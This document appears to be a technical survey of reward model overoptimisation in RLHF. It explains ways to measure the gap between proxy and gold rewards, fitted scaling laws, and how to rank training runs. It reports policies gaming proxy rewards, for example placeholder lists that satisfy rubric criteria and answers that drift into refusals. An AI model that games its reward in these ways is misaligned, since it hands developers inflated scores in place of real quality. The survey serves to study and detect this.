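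## Measuring the size of the divergence

A developer can measure the divergence by subtracting the observed win rate from the win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the proxy scores.

### Predicted against observed win rate

Suppose a policy's answer scores 1.5 higher than the opponent's on every prompt. Since sigmoid(1.5) is 0.82, people should prefer the policy's answer 82% of the time. If they prefer it only 58% of the time, the win rate is 24 percentage points below the prediction.

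Log-odds are a better unit for this shortfall than percentage points, because near 100% even a large increase in the score advantage barely changes the win rate. The log-odds of a win rate p are log(p/(1 − p)), which inverts the sigmoid to recover a score difference. A win rate of 58% has log-odds of 0.32, about a fifth of the 1.5 that the reward model predicted.

The score advantage varies between prompts, so the developer should apply the sigmoid to each pair before averaging. Suppose the policy leads by 4 on half of the prompts and trails by 1 on the other half. Its mean lead is still 1.5, but its predicted chances of winning are 98% and 27%, which average 63%. An observed win rate of 58% is 5 points below that average. Applying the sigmoid to the mean lead instead would have made the divergence look almost five times as large.

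The reward model also needs calibrating first. Suppose that on labelled pairs from before training, people chose the higher-scoring answer only 70% of the time when the scores differed by 1.5. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, not 1.5, so the reward model was overconfident even before training. Multiplying every score difference by 0.85/1.5, or about 0.56, corrects this. In the first example, the corrected prediction is 70%, so the observed 58% is nearly two-fifths of the predicted advantage instead of a fifth.

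With real data, the developer finds the multiplier that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on a validation set. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy reward models this way. Their training labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, however small the difference, so they contained no information about how confident the proxy should be. The validation pairs should come from the starting policy. If they came from the last checkpoint, the multiplier would shrink until the predictions fitted, which would hide the divergence.

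### Measures that use a gold score

If a gold model scores every checkpoint, the simplest measure of divergence is z_p − z_g, the normalised proxy score minus the normalised gold score. Normalising both scores on the starting policy's answers makes the gap zero at the start of the run.

Wang and colleagues also use a ratio that they call the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

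Both gains are measured from the starting policy to the checkpoint. An index of 0 means that the gold score has risen as much as the proxy score, and 1 means that it has not risen at all. The index exceeds 1 only if the gold score has fallen below its starting value. It is negative if the gold score has risen more than the proxy score, which happened early in training for one combination of policy and reward model. The ratio is unstable when the proxy score has barely changed, so Wang and colleagues compute it only for proxy gains of at least 0.25 standard deviations.

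Noise can raise the capture index above zero even if the policy has not learned to exploit anything. If both scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, choosing answers by proxy score raises the gold score ρ times as much as it raises the proxy score, so noise alone gives an index of 1 − ρ. The proxies that Wang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold score, which gives an index of roughly 0.29. Best-of-n sampling, which involves no learning, produced indices of 0.24 to 0.37 at a KL divergence of 4 nats. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the indices were 0.41 to 0.66, so noise probably accounts for much of the divergence, but not all of it.

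The drop from the peak, which is the highest gold score in the run minus the final one, measures lost quality directly. Taking the raw maximum inflates the drop, just as picking the best of many checkpoints inflates a win rate. In simulations with no real decline, Wang and colleagues found an average drop of 0.09 standard deviations using the raw maximum. They reduced this to 0.02 by averaging neighbouring points and comparing the highest average with the mean of the last three points. The drops in their main runs were at most 0.10, so the raw method could have produced similar figures from noise.

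Averages can also hide what happens to the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) therefore standardises the proxy and gold scores and compares their whole distributions using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. A distribution doesn't show which answer received which score, so a developer would still need to check whether the two models give high scores to the same answers.

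### Measures that count disagreements

When the proxy score comes from a judge model with a rubric, the developer can compare its verdict on each criterion with that of a stronger "gold" judge. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the overclaim fraction as the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied and the gold judge rejects. If all criteria have equal weight, the gap between the two judges' scores equals the overclaim fraction minus the share of criteria that only the gold judge marks as satisfied. In the paper's data, that second share was never above 3.1%, so almost all of the gap came from overclaiming.

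An ordinary reward model has no criteria, but the developer can similarly count how often it scores the policy's answer above the opponent's when raters prefer the opponent's. The count depends only on which answer scores higher, so a few extremely high scores can't dominate it.

A developer can check whether the reward model can still guide training by measuring its accuracy on the policy's own answers. The developer samples two answers to each prompt from one checkpoint, asks people or a gold model which is better, and counts how often the reward model agrees. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tracked accuracy against a gold model while training policies to summarise Reddit posts. As KL grew in ordinary training, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score collapsed and the reward model's accuracy fell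 towards 50%, the level expected from random guessing.

They also measured how often the reward model pushed training in the wrong direction. GRPO makes an answer more probable only if it scores above its group's average. Suppose four answers have proxy scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and gold scores of 1, 4, 3 and 0. The reward model ranks four of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 67%. But the first answer is above the proxy average and below the gold average, and the third is below the proxy average and above the gold average, so training pushes two of the four answers the wrong way. In the ordinary runs, the share of answers pushed the wrong way grew during training.

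*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited training data of the same kind may not prevent the loss of accuracy. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the version that best fits the starting policy's answers is generally not the one that best fits its later answers.

Ackermann and colleagues correct for this by retraining the reward model on the old pairs, with more weight on the pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. One could use the same weights to estimate the reward model's accuracy on new answers without new labels. This works best early in a run, because later a few heavily weighted pairs would dominate the estimate.

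Accuracy on a fixed benchmark is less informative. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. They divided the gain in gold score from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the gold model itself, with identical settings. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce very different policies. The ratio is useful in experiments because it separates the proxy's faults from the limits of the training method. It is impractical when people are the reference, because training a policy directly on their judgements is too expensive.

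### One run under every measure

The figures below come from an invented run in which the opponent is the starting policy. The score gains are in standard deviations.

| Step | 0 | 100 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| Gold gain | 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Predicted win rate | 50% | 54% | 70% | 79% | 84% |
| Human win rate | 50% | 51% | 64% | 68% | 64% |
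| Share of predicted log-odds achieved | none | 25% | 68% | 57% | 35% |
| Normalised gap | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Capture index | none | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Drop from peak so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Reward model wins that raters reject | 15% | 17% | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | 72% | 72% | 68% | 61% | 60% |

Step 800 is the best checkpoint by both gold score and human win rate, but it looks worse than step 400 on the gap, the capture index, the rejected wins and accuracy. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the smallest gap would keep the untrained policy, whose gap is zero because it has not yet made any gains.

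The capture index is highest at step 100, even though nothing has gone wrong by then. Both gains are tiny at that point, so a measurement error of up to 0.1 in the gold gain could put the index anywhere from 0.25 to 1.25. Requiring a proxy gain of at least 0.25 excludes this checkpoint.

The drop from the peak is zero at step 800, although the gold score has risen only a little over half as much as the proxy score. Accuracy has the opposite weakness, falling by 7 points between steps 400 and 800, when the answers are improving, but by only 1 point afterwards, when they are getting worse. Part of the earlier fall could be because the policy's answers have become more alike and harder to rank.

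At step 1,200 the capture index is 0.65, but a run whose gold score was still rising could have the same value. Computing the index over each interval shows the decline, because a value above 1 means the gold score fell during that interval. From step 400 to 800, the proxy gained 0.6 and the gold score gained 0.2, for an index of 0.67. From step 800 to 1,200, the proxy gained another 0.4 and the gold score lost 0.2, for an index of 1.5.

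The gold score and the win rate are therefore the figures to use when choosing a checkpoint. The other measures show how much of the proxy's rise a developer should discount. If there is room for only one, the share of predicted log-odds achieved is a good choice because it requires only human ratings and a calibrated reward model.

### The founding experiment

The most influential measurements of this divergence come from Gao and colleagues, who fitted formulas to it in 2022. The experiment had four steps:

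1. A GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to instructions.
2. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 of these pairs.
3. The researchers set aside a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the policy against each proxy, by PPO without a KL penalty or by best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

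The gold score rose and later fell as optimisation continued. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

The gold score is zero at the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data, and they differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how quickly the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it later declines.

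Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero when d = a/(2b). Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | exp(a/b − 1) | a/(2b) |
| Gold score at the peak | b exp(a/b − 1) | a²/(4b) |
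| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | exp(a/b) | a/b |

One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 for a reinforcement learning run. The gold score peaks at 0.9 when d = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL of 20 nats. The gain disappears at 148 nats. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when the KL is 4 nats, or about 150 samples. The gain disappears at 16 nats.

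The exponential makes the predicted peak for reinforcement learning very sensitive to small errors in the fit. If the true b in this example were 0.18 instead of 0.20, the peak would be at 35 nats instead of 20. A peak predicted from a run that hasn't yet reached it is therefore a rough guess.

The reinforcement learning formula also fails near the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but the result predicted later scores much worse. They had better evidence for the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000 and which then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores is harder to forecast than the gold score itself.

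These curves average over many prompts, and individual prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

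### What moves the curve

The peaks came later and were higher with larger proxy reward models. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy size, while b fell steadily as the proxy grew. They attributed b mainly to inaccurate scores for unfamiliar answers, and took its decline as a sign that larger reward models are more robust.

More preference data also helped, although the constants followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons clearly improved results, but going through the same comparisons four times did not improve them at all.

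Policy size had little effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores, which was nearly the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much periodic retraining of the reward model raises the final gold score. If the developer divides a run of total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the increase is b × d × log k. With b = 0.2, d = 4.5 and four stages, that is about 1.2. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the distances of the stages sum to d. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

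In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty acted like stopping early. At any given KL, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so runs with a penalty had a larger gap for the same gold score. This is another reason not to compare runs by the gap alone.

A penalty also limited the damage in later experiments, but the strength needed varied. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau in their gold scores to the penalty. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.001, scores fell 0.067 standard deviations from their peak, but they fell at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and 0.05. In one of Ono and colleagues' experiments, the gold score peaked at about 100 nats and then declined even with β = 0.01. Values of β are not comparable between reward models whose scores have different spreads, so neither result gives a safe setting for a new run.

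The biggest limitation of the founding experiment is that the gold model's scores were correct by definition, so the results leave out overoptimization caused by raters who choose answers that only appear good. Gao and colleagues also note that reward models resemble one another, so a proxy may match a gold model's scores more easily than human judgments. All the reported curves come from one set of instructions and policies of only two sizes.

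### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against their probabilities under the starting policy. The quantity β log(π/π₀) acts as an implicit reward, where π and π₀ are the probabilities of an answer under the trained and starting policies and β is a scaling constant.

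Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, win rates rose with KL and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint often did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data, so repeated training on the same examples can't explain the decline. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than the other two, and its largest model showed little or no decline.

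The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall on a square-root scale, but they don't show that the logarithm in the formula is right. The formula also can't describe a very long decline, because it has no lower limit and a win rate can't go below zero.

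For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both. The win rate and its drop from the peak are therefore better measures for comparing runs trained this way than the training statistics.

### The 2026 revision

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address what the earlier formulas left open, which is how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They propose that it grows roughly in proportion to

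√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget, the furthest the policy may move. The reasoning treats answers as independent draws from a bell curve of quality. Moving further from the starting policy allows a more selective choice among answers, but the comparisons contain only enough information to support a certain degree of selectivity. When K is well below log M, the policy has room to improve. When K is well above it, extra movement brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

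They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. Taking the square root of log M therefore made no detectable difference for that proxy, but √log M fitted significantly better than log M for the two larger ones.

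The main practical lesson is that more data of the same kind helps only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by 40%, and doubling from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it by only 3%.

The new law gives an upper limit on the gain that the best possible policy could achieve. That limit levels off and never falls, so the law does not replace the older formulas for describing a run. Log M is also unsuitable as a stopping point for reinforcement learning. For 300,000 comparisons log M is 12.6 nats, yet the policies that Wang and colleagues trained with far fewer comparisons moved 112 to 261 nats without a collapse in gold score. Aouad and colleagues tested their law only by selecting or reweighting answers from the starting policy, and they name policy training and human preferences as the next things to try.

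*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a policy perfectly optimises a reward with a KL penalty of strength λ, the gain in that reward is exactly λ times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the KL divergence from the starting policy plus the KL divergence in the other direction. The paper presents this as disproving the square-root rule. However, the two agree when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, because the exact gain is then σ√(2 KL). The square-root rule is best seen as an approximation whose accuracy depends on how the scores are distributed.

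Their result also lets a developer forecast the gold score before training starts. The developer can sample answers from the starting policy, weight each by exp(proxy score/λ), and compute the weighted average of the gold scores. This estimates the gold score of a policy that optimised the proxy perfectly. In their experiments, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while PPO and GRPO fell well short, so a real run may differ from the forecast. With a small λ, a few answers receive nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable.

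### Can a biased judge produce the divergence?

All these measures except the human win rates can inherit errors from the gold model or judge. Yang and colleagues argue that the shape of the curves can still be trusted. They trained policies on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the training judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge to grade the same answers every 20 steps. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 240 and then declined while the training judge's score kept rising. They reason that a constant bias in either judge would shift its whole curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. Such a bias would change the size of the gap between the curves, so they don't interpret that size.

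The argument holds when the error is the same at every checkpoint. Some real biases seem to behave this way, such as the advantage Wang and colleagues found for policies from the reward model's own family.

A judge's average error can change during a run even if its scoring rule stays the same, because the policy's answers change. Suppose the gold judge takes 10 points off any answer with bullet points, even though readers don't mind them. At step 240 the policy uses them in 10% of its answers, and at step 600 in 90%, so the average deduction grows from 1 point to 9. If true quality rises by 5 points over the same period, the gold score falls by 3. If the training judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points, its score rises, and the chart looks like overoptimization.

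The gold judge can also understate the divergence. If it overrates a style that the policy is learning, its score can keep rising while quality falls, as happened with the policies that learned to refuse requests in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Finding no divergence is therefore no more reliable than finding one.

Averaging a judge's scores can mislead even when the judge always ranks answers correctly. Suppose two answers have true quality 5 and 5 at one checkpoint and 9 and 3 at a later one, so the mean rises from 5 to 6. A judge whose scale stops at 6 gives 5 and 5, then 6 and 3, so its mean falls from 5 to 4.5. Rubric scores have such a ceiling because an answer can't do better than satisfy every criterion.

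Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy, so they also looked at the answers. Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure. This supports their view that quality really fell.

Judge error is a less likely explanation for a large decline in the gold score than for a small one. On the scientific questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. If answer quality had not fallen, the judge's average error would have had to change by at least 22 points in a few hundred steps. On the medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, so a change of 3 points would be enough. Human grades for a sample of answers from the peak and from the end of the run would show how much the judge's error changed.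 If it changed by much less than the gold score fell, most of the decline came from worse answers.

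## Ranking the runs in a set

The ranking of two runs can depend on which checkpoints and prompts the developer compares. A developer who chooses these after seeing the curves can often find a comparison that their preferred run wins, so developers should record these choices before the first evaluation.

### Fixing the horizon and the prompts

The horizon is the last training step included in the comparison. A run that stopped early may look better only because it had less time to decline. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs with rubric rewards, training ended at step 559, while the runs it was compared with reached step 600. Its late average therefore leaves out the last three evaluations, where a declining policy would score lowest. This favors the run, but it still finished below the baseline.

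Training reward is no substitute for testing every run on the same new prompts. *CircuitLens* (2026) compared ways of choosing mathematics problems for reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Each method gave the policy different problems, so the training rewards did not measure performance on a common test. With one method, the policy failed most of its training problems and had an average reward of 0.265, yet it scored highest on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Another method reached a reward of 0.775 but did worse on AIME, a competition test, than training on randomly chosen problems. Across all runs, training reward and later accuracy had a correlation of −0.18.

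The mix of evaluation tasks also needs to be held fixed. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that longer training kept raising scores on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers, while scores fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions. Whether the later checkpoint ranks higher depends on how much weight each test gets.

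### Peak, final checkpoint, late window or equal KL

The developer also has to decide which part of each run to compare. Suppose two runs have these win rates and KL divergences from the starting policy:

| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, win rate | 56% | 62% | 66% | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Run B, win rate | 52% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 61% | 62% |
| Run A, KL in nats | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 |
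| Run B, KL in nats | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Run A has the higher peak win rate, 66% against 62%. Run B leads by 8 points at the final checkpoint and averages 61% against 58% over steps 400 to 600. If the runs had ended at step 300, A would have led by 9 points.

Runs A and B have almost the same win rate at equal KL, 56% or 57% at 4 nats and 62% at 9 or 10 nats. B may be a slower version of A that has not yet reached its peak, in which case its better final result is little evidence about its settings.

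| Comparison | Decision it serves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | Which saved checkpoint to release | Hides later decline, and favours runs with more checkpoints or noisier scores |
| Final checkpoint | Which settings to use when training for a fixed time without a reliable reference | Rests on one reading, which may be unusually high or low |
| Average over a late window | Which settings hold up under continued training | Penalises a run for a decline that early stopping would avoid |
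| Equal KL | Which reward model gives the most improvement for a given amount of change | Makes a slow run look safe, and leaves out distances that only one run reached |

A developer who plans to release the best checkpoint should compare the runs' peaks and use new prompts for the final estimate, because picking the highest score inflates the estimate. A developer who wants a recipe for future runs may care more about the late window, especially if those runs won't have an expensive judge to monitor them. It is best to name one main comparison and report the others alongside it.

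Equal KL is the hardest condition to arrange. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen and colleagues judge a reward model in principle by the quality lost relative to the best policy within the same KL limit. They could not find that policy or control KL precisely, so in practice they compared policies trained with identical settings. A developer who evaluates checkpoints frequently can instead interpolate between the results on either side of a chosen KL.

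### Rubric dropout: similar peaks, different declines

Yang and colleagues' study shows how much the choice between peak and late window can matter. They tested rubric dropout, which removes a random share of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. If a policy has learned a shortcut for satisfying one criterion, the shortcut earns no reward on steps where that criterion is missing. Within a step, all answers to the same prompt are scored against the same reduced rubric, so their rewards stay comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

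Each policy was trained for 600 steps. The table gives the results for policies with 8 billion parameters trained on medical questions. The second row is the gold score plus the reported gap between the judges.

| | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward, steps 400–600 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
| Training judge's score on new prompts, steps 400–600 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
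| Gold score on new prompts, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Highest gold score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Fall from the highest score to the late average | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Training reward ranks the three runs in the opposite order to the late gold score, but the training rewards differ by only 0.4 points and are all close to the maximum. Yang and colleagues trained four more medical policies, three with other dropout rates and one with a method called POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a policy's answers differ. Across all seven runs, the correlation between training reward and late gold score is about 0.1, so training reward was useless for ranking these runs but did not reliably reverse their order.

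Without dropout, the gold score peaked near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same prompts climbed to 72%. The peaks of the three runs were within 0.6 points of one another. The run with 50% dropout led the run without dropout by 0.3 points at their peaks and by 1.9 points in the late window. The lead grew because the score with dropout declined less.

A developer who can find and keep the best checkpoint would therefore gain little from dropout on this task. Finding it requires a gold judge, which in this study cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has no gold judge and has to train for a fixed time.

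POW3R's ranking depends even more on whether runs are compared by peak or by late average. Its peak of 31.0 is almost the same as the baseline's, but its late average of 27.0 is the lowest of the seven. It also trailed the baseline at every checkpoint where the two could be matched, but these comparisons are weaker evidence than separate experiments would be, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run share nearly all their training.

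The declines were much larger on scientific questions. The 8-billion-parameter runs with no dropout, 30% dropout and 50% dropout peaked at 67.5, 69.4 and 69.8, then fell to about 46, 51 and 53 by step 600. The run without dropout also ranked last by training reward, so choosing a run by training reward would have led to a better choice than on the medical questions.

Dropout might only have postponed a decline until after the runs ended at 600 steps. Yang and colleagues therefore continued the runs with no dropout and 50% dropout to two full passes through the data, up from about 1.3 in the main experiment. The run with dropout stayed ahead on both subjects.

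### How firm a one-point lead is

Nearly every setting in the study had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, where Yang and colleagues trained two policies with 50% dropout. Their late gold scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the single run without dropout. The main results use the first dropout run, which puts dropout 3.0 points ahead, whereas using the second would have put it 0.1 points behind.

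The repeat runs also affect the comparison with block dropout, a variant that removes similar criteria together so that a near-duplicate of a removed criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. Its two runs scored 25.1 and 25.9. The paper compares the later run of each kind, which puts block dropout 2.8 points ahead, but comparing the earlier runs puts it 1.1 points behind.

These two pairs of runs suggest a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between runs with the same settings. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, which is larger than either medical lead in the table above. This estimate is very rough because it uses only four runs, and 8-billion-parameter policies may vary less. But the data don't justify treating a one-point lead as real.

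The overall pattern is more convincing. Yang and colleagues tested three policy sizes on two subjects, for six comparisons. In all six, the average result for the two dropout rates was better than the result without dropout, by about 0.9 to 6.7 points. This would still be true if the worse repeat run replaced the better one. If dropout made no difference, all six differences would have the same sign only about one time in 32. Together, these results are reasonable evidence that dropout helps late in training, as measured by this gold judge.

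The six comparisons don't settle which dropout rate is better. The 50% rate had the higher late score in four of them, but using the other repeat run would make it three each. The sweep of dropout rates on the 8-billion-parameter medical policy is similarly uneven, with scores of 28.7, 29.2, 28.5 and 30.1 for 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. One would expect a dip like the one at 40% if differences of a point are mostly noise.

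### More accurate judges that trained worse policies

Some developers try to rank runs before training by choosing the most accurate reward model. Raychev and colleagues tested this with two kinds of judge model for creative writing. One kind writes out its reasoning before choosing between two stories, and the other answers directly. Both learned from the choices of a larger gold judge, which had learned from votes on stories posted to Reddit.

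On a fixed set of pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at all five sizes tested. The researchers then used each judge to train policies. At every step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge compared them, and DPO made the preferred story more probable. The researchers calculated Elo ratings for the resulting policies from the gold judge's comparisons.

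| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the direct judge's policy at its peak, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
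| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Policies trained by direct judges were rated higher in seven of the eight settings, and five of the intervals exclude zero. Their average lead was 126 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 67%. Averaging each run's five best checkpoints gave the same seven wins, so the result does not depend on a single checkpoint. These policies also lost less between their peak and their final checkpoint, 60 points on average compared with 130. Comparing final checkpoints would therefore have widened the average lead to nearly 200 points.

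These results are specific to the judges tested. The direct judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Each setting had only one run per judge, and four of the settings share the judges with 4 billion parameters. If those judges happened to be unusually good or bad, all four results would shift together.

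Like the direct judges, the gold judge answers directly, so it may share biases with them that people do not have. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the gold judge rated the direct judge's policy higher even though 94% of the stories from that policy's best checkpoint opened with the same line.

The direct judges' policies won 42 of the second judge's 80 comparisons, an inconclusive result. These comparisons used the best checkpoints from two of these settings. They won 17 of 40 in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges.

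Even so, the result suggests that the gold ratings overstate the advantage. Leads of 135 and 269 points predict win rates of 69% and 82%, or about 60 wins out of 80. The 95% interval for the observed 42 wins ends at 63%, well below the predicted 75%. The advantage was likely to shrink somewhat, because the second judge used a different rubric and the checkpoints had been chosen by their gold ratings, which inflates those ratings. Both judges also belong to the Qwen3 family, so human raters would be a better check.

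### One run whose rank changed in ten steps

The run that trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a reasoning judge of the same size also shows how unreliable a final checkpoint can be. The policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 502 at step 460, even as the judge rated it higher.

For comparison, the researchers trained another policy with the same kind of judge before it had received any training on story preferences. These are the gold ratings of the two policies:

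| | Trained judge | Untrained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 803 | 542 |
| Step 450 | 577 | 414 |
| Step 460 | 502 | 542 |

At step 450 the trained judge's policy was 163 points ahead, and ten steps later it was 40 points behind. Using a window of late steps would have given a steadier comparison than either step alone.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

A reward model benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of prompts with answers marked as better or worse. Training a policy takes far longer than running a benchmark, so a reliable benchmark would save a lot of work.

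Ivison and colleagues used four reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. Two of the reward models were trained on the UltraFeedback dataset and two on a larger mixture of datasets.

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average on all evaluations after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion parameters, mixture | 79.8 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
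| 70 billion parameters, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion parameters, mixture | 73.9 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy produced the policy with the lowest overall average. The averages span only 1.2 points, though, so the safer conclusion is that a 19-point advantage on the benchmark brought no visible benefit. The reward model that produced the best win rate ranked third on the overall average, so here too the ranking depends on the evaluation used.

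Wen and colleagues, who had found only moderate correlations between accuracy and policy quality, also checked how the policy from the most accurate reward model ranked among the policies from all nine. Its score was one divided by its rank, so first place scored 1, second 1/2, and third 1/3. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Picking a reward model at random would average about 0.31, so choosing by accuracy helped, but with PPO the average was about what a policy that always ranked second would score.

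*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark in which the reward model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling. The scores were much less useful for predicting PPO results. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, very low scores were a warning sign, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

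The match between reward model and policy mattered more than the reward model's benchmark score. When the two had started from different models, training often brought no improvement, even with a top-scoring reward model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model instead of using the published reward model directly.

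They reported the best intermediate checkpoint from each reward model's PPO runs, so they compared only peaks. By that measure, a reward model that a policy soon learns to exploit could look as good as one that resists exploitation for longer. The runs with and without rubric dropout, for example, had nearly equal peaks. Comparing checkpoints from late in training might have revealed differences between reward models that seemed equal.

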